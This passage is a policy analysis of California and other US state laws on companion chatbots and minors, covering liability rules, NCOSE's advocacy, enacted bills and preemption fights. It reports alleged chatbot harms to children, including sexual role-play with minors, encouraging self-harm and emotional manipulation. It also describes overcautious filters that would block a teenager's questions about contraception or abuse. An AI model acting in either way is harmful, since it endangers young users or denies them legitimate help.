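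Washington's law does not define "suggestive dialogue". Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told legislators in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that courts would have to judge tone, context and intent, and that companies would restrict harmless conversations to be safe. The worry is reasonable, since a compliment on a prom dress could be kind or suggestive depending on the messages around it. Reason Foundation also proposed a defense for companies that act in good faith, but its draft excludes violations of the sexual-content clause.

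Health questions are a more serious problem. A 15-year-old girl who asks how contraception works, or whether something a relative did was abuse, needs an answer that mentions sex. SB 243 doesn't restrict such answers. SB 300 has no exception for education and doesn't excuse operators who take reasonable measures, so a cautious operator might refuse to give them. The GUARD Act as introduced could even have covered a chatbot that, like a counselor, encouraged a girl to describe what had happened to her. The word "erotically" in the amended version largely solves this. Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, and advice on contraception is neither obscene nor romantic.

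Fiction is hard to separate from role-play. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot could probably help a teenager write a love story about two other people, but it could not play the teenager's boyfriend. Washington's clause does not distinguish between the two, so a love scene in a story the teenager and chatbot write together might count as suggestive dialogue.

The trade groups opposing SB 300, including TechNet, argued that a single failure could make a company liable "regardless of the safeguards deployed". Language models give varied answers to the same prompt, and no filter catches everything, so a company facing that rule would have reason to block much more than the law forbids. NetChoice, another technology trade association, objected that a New Hampshire bill, SB 263, would criminalize otherwise lawful speech when a chatbot provided it to a minor. For example, a chatbot might not be allowed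 to repeat passages from a novel that a library can lend to a teenager.

Supporters of SB 300 think the stricter duty is worth this drawback. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy wants operators to "actually prevent" exposure to explicit material. The Assembly privacy committee replied to the trade groups that if the bill did create so much liability, "it raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". This is a good answer for a romantic character whose maker cannot stop it from engaging in explicit role-play with children. It is weaker for a general assistant, where the filter that blocks erotica may also block the girl's question about contraception.

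### Why NCOSE wants chatbots to count as products

Legislators who ban particular content have to anticipate what chatbots will do. Product liability doesn't require this, which may be why NCOSE put it first in its Maryland testimony. In a statement on the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, NCOSE (2025) commended the sponsors for classifying AI "as a product, not a service". McNamara argued that carmakers and medical device companies thrive under product liability and that it gives them a financial reason to make safer goods. Vaccines are a counterexample, since lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market before Congress limited their liability in 1986.

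Calling a chatbot a product changes what a plaintiff has to prove. Someone injured by a service must usually show negligence, meaning the provider failed to take reasonable care. Someone injured by a product can often rely on strict liability, under which even a careful manufacturer is liable if a defect in the product caused the injury. To prove a design defect, the boy's family might show that a safer design was feasible, such as a filter on every account registered to a minor. But courts developed these rules for physical goods, and companies can argue that software falls outside them.

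NCOSE supports two liability proposals that set different standards. According to NCOSE's *A.I. LEAD Act*, the federal bill would make companies liable if they failed to use reasonable care in design or warnings, broke an express warranty, or distributed a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Individuals and attorneys general could sue, and companies could not cap damages in their terms of service.

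The People-First Chatbot Bill, which NCOSE has endorsed, is much stricter. Winters and colleagues would make a provider liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care". They compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire and an airbag that fails. Both of those products are defective, but the bill's liability section does not mention a defect. Read literally, the section could make a company pay for harm caused by a chatbot's advice even if no chatbot could have worked better. A court might still require a defect, because the sentence after the liability rule classes chatbots as products for ordinary product liability suits.

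In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, gave an early ruling in the Setzer case on whether a chatbot app is a product. She allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed, and treated Character.AI's app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts.

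Her distinction will be difficult to apply because a companion does its harm through words. A family can argue that the defect was a missing filter, and the company can reply that the complaint is actually about what the chatbot said. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. A state could settle the question under its own liability law by declaring chatbots to be products, but it could not remove any First Amendment protection their output has.

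Companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This defense fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies. It is more plausible where a user wrote the character's personality, as on Character.AI. Calling the chatbot a product also helps a plaintiff get around Section 230, because the claim then concerns the company's design choices. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over Snapchat's speed filter on that reasoning. But the label alone would not defeat Section 230, because state law cannot override a federal immunity.

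SB 243's private right of action is narrower but simpler to use. A person who suffers an injury in fact from a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. The family doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is a product or how much the injury is worth in dollars, but they must show that the operator broke one of the statute's specific duties. If the missing filter is the violation, a court might count it once, no matter how many messages got through. Adam's Law also allows private suits but does not guarantee $1,000 per violation. Under that law, a child can sue over financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000, and over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

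A product liability suit over a death like Sewell Setzer's could bring far more than $1,000, but the family would have to prove that a defect in the product caused the death. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation.

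## How the state laws fared

California's SB 243 lost some of its early supporters before it became law. The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 in June 2025. The Assembly then narrowed it, exempting some products and removing a requirement for outside audits. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support just before the final votes because they thought negotiations had weakened the bill. One group objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers.

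The weaker bill passed on final votes of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Governor Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 was stricter and would have kept minors from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. Newsom wrote that its restrictions could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He also argued that the state cannot prepare young people for a future full of AI by stopping them from using it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, replied that he had sided with "Big Tech" over families whose children had died. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, blamed the tech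 lobby and promised to try again.

Newsom's prediction was plausible, because few companies could honestly say that their companion chatbot was not foreseeably capable of a sexual exchange with a child. Supporters could accept the prediction and still want the bill if they believed that children should not use a product its maker cannot make safe. McNamara makes much the same argument about chatbots in general.

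The veto also suited companies that preferred the milder bill, SB 243. Lima-Strong reports that two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, had come to support it as an alternative to AB 1064. TechNet opposed both bills.

### California's second attempt

Three more California bills on chatbots and children advanced in 2026. SB 300, Padilla's attempt to tighten SB 243's sexual-content clause, passed the Senate 38 to 0 and an Assembly committee 12 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. But on August 30 the Assembly moved it to the inactive file at a member's request (GovBuddy), and it died when the session ended. It had probably become unnecessary, because the legislature was about to pass SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which deletes the clause SB 300 would have amended.

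AB 2023, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was a companion bill to SB 1119. It had passed the Assembly by June, and searches found no later vote. Wicks became one of SB 1119's three authors, so legislators probably no longer needed AB 2023.

SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It requires independent audits, which the Assembly had removed from SB 243, and draws on AB 1064 for its list of outputs that companies must guard against, such as encouragement of self-harm and emotional manipulation. Unlike AB 1064, it requires only reasonable measures against these outputs. A company with good safeguards can therefore admit minors even if the safeguards sometimes fail, which largely addresses Newsom's objection from the year before.

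The new law also changes how operators must treat a 15-year-old who says she is 21. *Adam's Law*, by two lawyers at ZwillGen (Eichen and Leong, 2026), explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. In an app, the operator will mostly rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. On a website, it will probably have to meet standards that California's attorney general proposed in May, which allow face scans and government ID but not a user's own statement. The phone's age bracket may be the weaker check, because it depends on the age someone entered when setting up the account.

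An operator that identifies and excludes minors is exempt from most of the law's other duties. This gives companies a reason to keep minors out, as NCOSE wants, but does not require them to.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had listed TechNet, CCIA and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the bill's opponents. The bill later became less demanding in at least one respect. The April version required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs that a child was at substantial risk. Under the final law, as Eichen and Leong describe it, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify the parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

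Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to CalMatters.

### Enforcement so far

Searches found no lawsuit or enforcement action under SB 243. States have sued chatbot companies, but under other laws. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character.AI in January for allegedly preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Downard's *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania asked a court in May to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

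Private suits are more common. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots. The families of Sewell Setzer and of Juliana, the 13-year-old whose case NCOSE describes, settled with Character.AI in January 2026. Because the Setzer case settled, no jury or appeals court will use it to decide whether a chatbot app is a product, the question NCOSE wants legislatures to resolve.

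### The other states

Legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Most failed, but Inside Privacy (2026) lists nine states whose governors signed laws on minors' use of AI companions. Most of the nine require a clear notice to minors that the chatbot is not human, and many require operators to prevent, or take reasonable measures to prevent, sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue.

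The table takes its bill numbers and labels from *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that promotes its own model bill. "Extreme harms" appears to mean dangers such as self-harm, and "manipulative features" are designs that foster attachment.

| State | Bill enacted in 2026 | What it protects minors from | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
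| Washington | HB 2225 | Manipulative features | Reminders every three hours that the chatbot is AI |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | Extreme harms | Injured people can sue |
| Idaho | S 1297 | Extreme harms | Parental tools for under-13s, and for teenagers depending on risk |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | Extreme harms | Same parental tools as Idaho |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | Extreme harms | Same parental tools as Idaho |
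| Georgia | SB 540 | Some manipulative features | Parental tools for all minors |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Extreme harms | Parental tools for all minors |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | Extreme harms | Age estimation, and parental tools for all minors |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | Extreme harms | As proposed, some duties required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of age |

Seven of the nine laws have the same label as SB 243, which suggests that most states chose something closer to SB 243 than to AB 1064. But the labels are one group's judgment, and Inside Privacy finds limits on manipulative techniques in many of the laws.

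Other counts of state laws differ because it is unclear which laws to include. In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with laws on consumer chatbots, including Rhode Island and New York. Public Citizen also lists two laws in Tennessee. Arizona's legislature passed HB 2311, but the governor vetoed it.

Maryland's HB 952, the bill NCOSE testified on, failed, and with it the group's three requests on product status, minors' data and parental control. The other Maryland chatbot bills in the tracker also failed, including HB 1250, one of several bills the tracker describes as taking a "data privacy approach". Some of the bills with this approach may be versions of the People-First draft that NCOSE endorsed, and none had become law by June 23.

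NCOSE's more ambitious aims did no better as separate bills. Illinois's HB 5044, the only bill the tracker labels "product liability", failed. So did Minnesota's HF 1991, which would have barred minors from using chatbots. New York came closer to an age limit by banning companions for minors on social media platforms, though the ban does not cover separate companion apps. Parental control fared best. Six of the nine states in the table require tools for parents, though most of these laws still allow children to use the product.

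### Who wrote the bills

The state laws are similar partly because the industry helped draft them. NPR reports that Google has been drafting chatbot laws around the country and that many state bills had heavy input from technology companies. Some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots. Bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry.

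The exemptions matter because some of the worst allegations concern general assistants. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, and in March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man who had died by suicide, sued Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. A law that exempts general assistants may still make role-play apps safer, but it would not protect a teenager who confides in the chatbot she uses for homework.

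A provision is not necessarily bad because industry drafted it, since companies know what their systems can detect. But companies also have an interest in delaying the point at which they owe a user protection. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, which compares similar bills in several states, quotes a critic who calls the bills' knowledge standards a "technical loophole". Under such wording, a company might have strong signs that a user is a child and still owe the child no special protection. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objected to the wording, but for different reasons.

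Enforcement is another weakness. One person quoted by Transformer points out that attorneys general in many states often have to ask for money. A law that only the attorney general can enforce may therefore have little effect, even if it is strict.

### Challenges in court

Searches found no lawsuit seeking to strike down a companion chatbot law. This could be because companies helped write some of the laws and openly supported others. Companies also have little to contest yet in Adam's Law, since most of its duties begin in July 2027.

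The closest cases concern other kinds of technology law. In April 2026, xAI sued over a Colorado law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters, claiming that the law restricts how developers design AI and compels them to speak on contentious issues (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people (Levy and Ortutay, 2026). These suits could produce rulings on how far the First Amendment protects AI design and output, but neither law regulates how a companion chatbot talks to a child.

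A lawsuit over social media warnings is more relevant to SB 243's disclosure rules. In November, NetChoice asked a federal judge to strike down a New York law that requires mental health labels on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* quotes NetChoice's argument that the state is forcing companies "to speak the state's preferred message", and notes that a court blocked a similar Colorado measure. A ruling for NetChoice would be a greater threat to SB 243's warning that companions may not suit some minors than to its plain notice that a chatbot is not human.

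Courts have blocked several state social media laws, and the free speech group FIRE expects chatbot laws to face the same trouble in court. The comparison is stronger for laws that restrict access or content than for laws that require a suicide protocol, which does not affect most conversations.

### The fight over preemption

In 2025, supporters of lighter AI regulation tried to get Congress to block state laws. A House budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which NCOSE opposed in the Trojan horse article. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

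On December 10, 2025, NCOSE urged the Trump administration not to stop state laws, but the president signed an executive order the next day. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework. It also asked Congress not to preempt state child safety laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits this exception with clearing the way for both Republican and Democratic states to act on chatbots.

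The exception mattered politically but gave states limited legal protection, because it appears in the order's request to Congress and not in its instructions to the task force. Searches found no lawsuit by the task force against a chatbot law.

In 2026 the dispute shifted to federal bills meant to protect children. NCOSE opposed preemption in House online safety bills and in a federal app-store bill. But MultiState warns that the GUARD Act, which NCOSE supports, might also displace state chatbot laws. On balance, that would serve NCOSE's goals if the federal age limit survived in court. If a court struck down the age limit but left the preemption in place, children could have less protection than the states now give them.

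As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing state chatbot laws. The House and Senate had both advanced child safety bills but still disagreed about the approach.

### NCOSE's case for state laws, and the case for one standard

McNamara argued that "AI-specific dangers require AI-specific rules", in reply to some supporters of preemption who said general child protection laws were enough. The Kentucky suit shows that a state can act against a chatbot company without a chatbot-specific law. But a suit normally comes after a child has been hurt, while a rule like SB 243's suicide protocol applies before anyone is hurt. McNamara's argument is therefore strongest for preventive duties. It is weaker for product liability, NCOSE's main request in Maryland, because that would apply existing product rules to chatbots.

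NCOSE also argues that states act faster than Congress, which has two chambers and must legislate for the whole country. Every state except Nebraska also has two chambers, but the record supports the claim about speed. California passed two chatbot laws while Congress passed none. The second replaced the special protections for minors in the first, which had been signed less than a year earlier. Supporters of state laws would see this as learning from experience, though companies that had just built the three-hour reminders might consider that work wasted.

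The case for one national standard rests partly on such costs. Companies offer the same chatbot everywhere, and a small developer may not be able to follow a dozen sets of rules. Padilla says in Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that California can set standards that affect the rest of the country. This also raises a democratic objection, because people elsewhere may have to use a product built to the rules of a legislature they did not elect.

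NCOSE answers that telemedicine and ride-sharing have thrived under varied state laws. Telemedicine is a poor example because doctors usually need a license in each state where they treat patients, which is a well-known obstacle. A better answer is that the chatbot laws resemble one another. Eichen and Leong note that, under the draft regulations, largely the same methods of estimating age would satisfy both California and Colorado. This resemblance also weakens NCOSE's claim that states are laboratories, because states that copy one California bill are not running separate experiments.

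The 2025 moratorium also poorly represented the case for a national standard, since it would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with a federal chatbot rule. NCOSE would find it harder to oppose a federal law with real duties, especially one that let states go further.

### What can be credited to NCOSE

Maryland's chatbot bill, the only state chatbot bill NCOSE is known to have addressed by name in testimony, failed. Utah passed an app store law, which is not a chatbot law, and NCOSE's statement praising it came after the legislature had acted. Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have since passed similar laws, as NCOSE had urged other states to do, but searches found no evidence that NCOSE influenced those legislatures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block the Texas law during an appeal, according to Inside Privacy.

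NCOSE has a better claim to have helped defeat the moratorium, because it campaigned publicly against the proposal and the Senate rejected it. Its contribution was probably small, because the attorneys general of forty states have more influence with senators than one advocacy group does, and NCOSE itself cited research showing that voters opposed the moratorium by three to one.

Many of the enacted laws match NCOSE's aims, but there is no sign that it was involved in them. Adam's Law restricts romantic role-play with children and gives parents more control, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee did not list NCOSE among the bill's supporters in April 2026. None of the four analyses of SB 243 listed it either. Bereaved parents' involvement is better documented. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, testified for SB 243 at several hearings. NPR reports that Cynthia Montoya, Juliana's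 mother, approached Colorado legislators about making chatbots safer for minors. The state passed its law this year. No evidence of comparable work by NCOSE, such as a letter to a committee or an acknowledgment from a bill's author, has been found for any of the nine states in the table.
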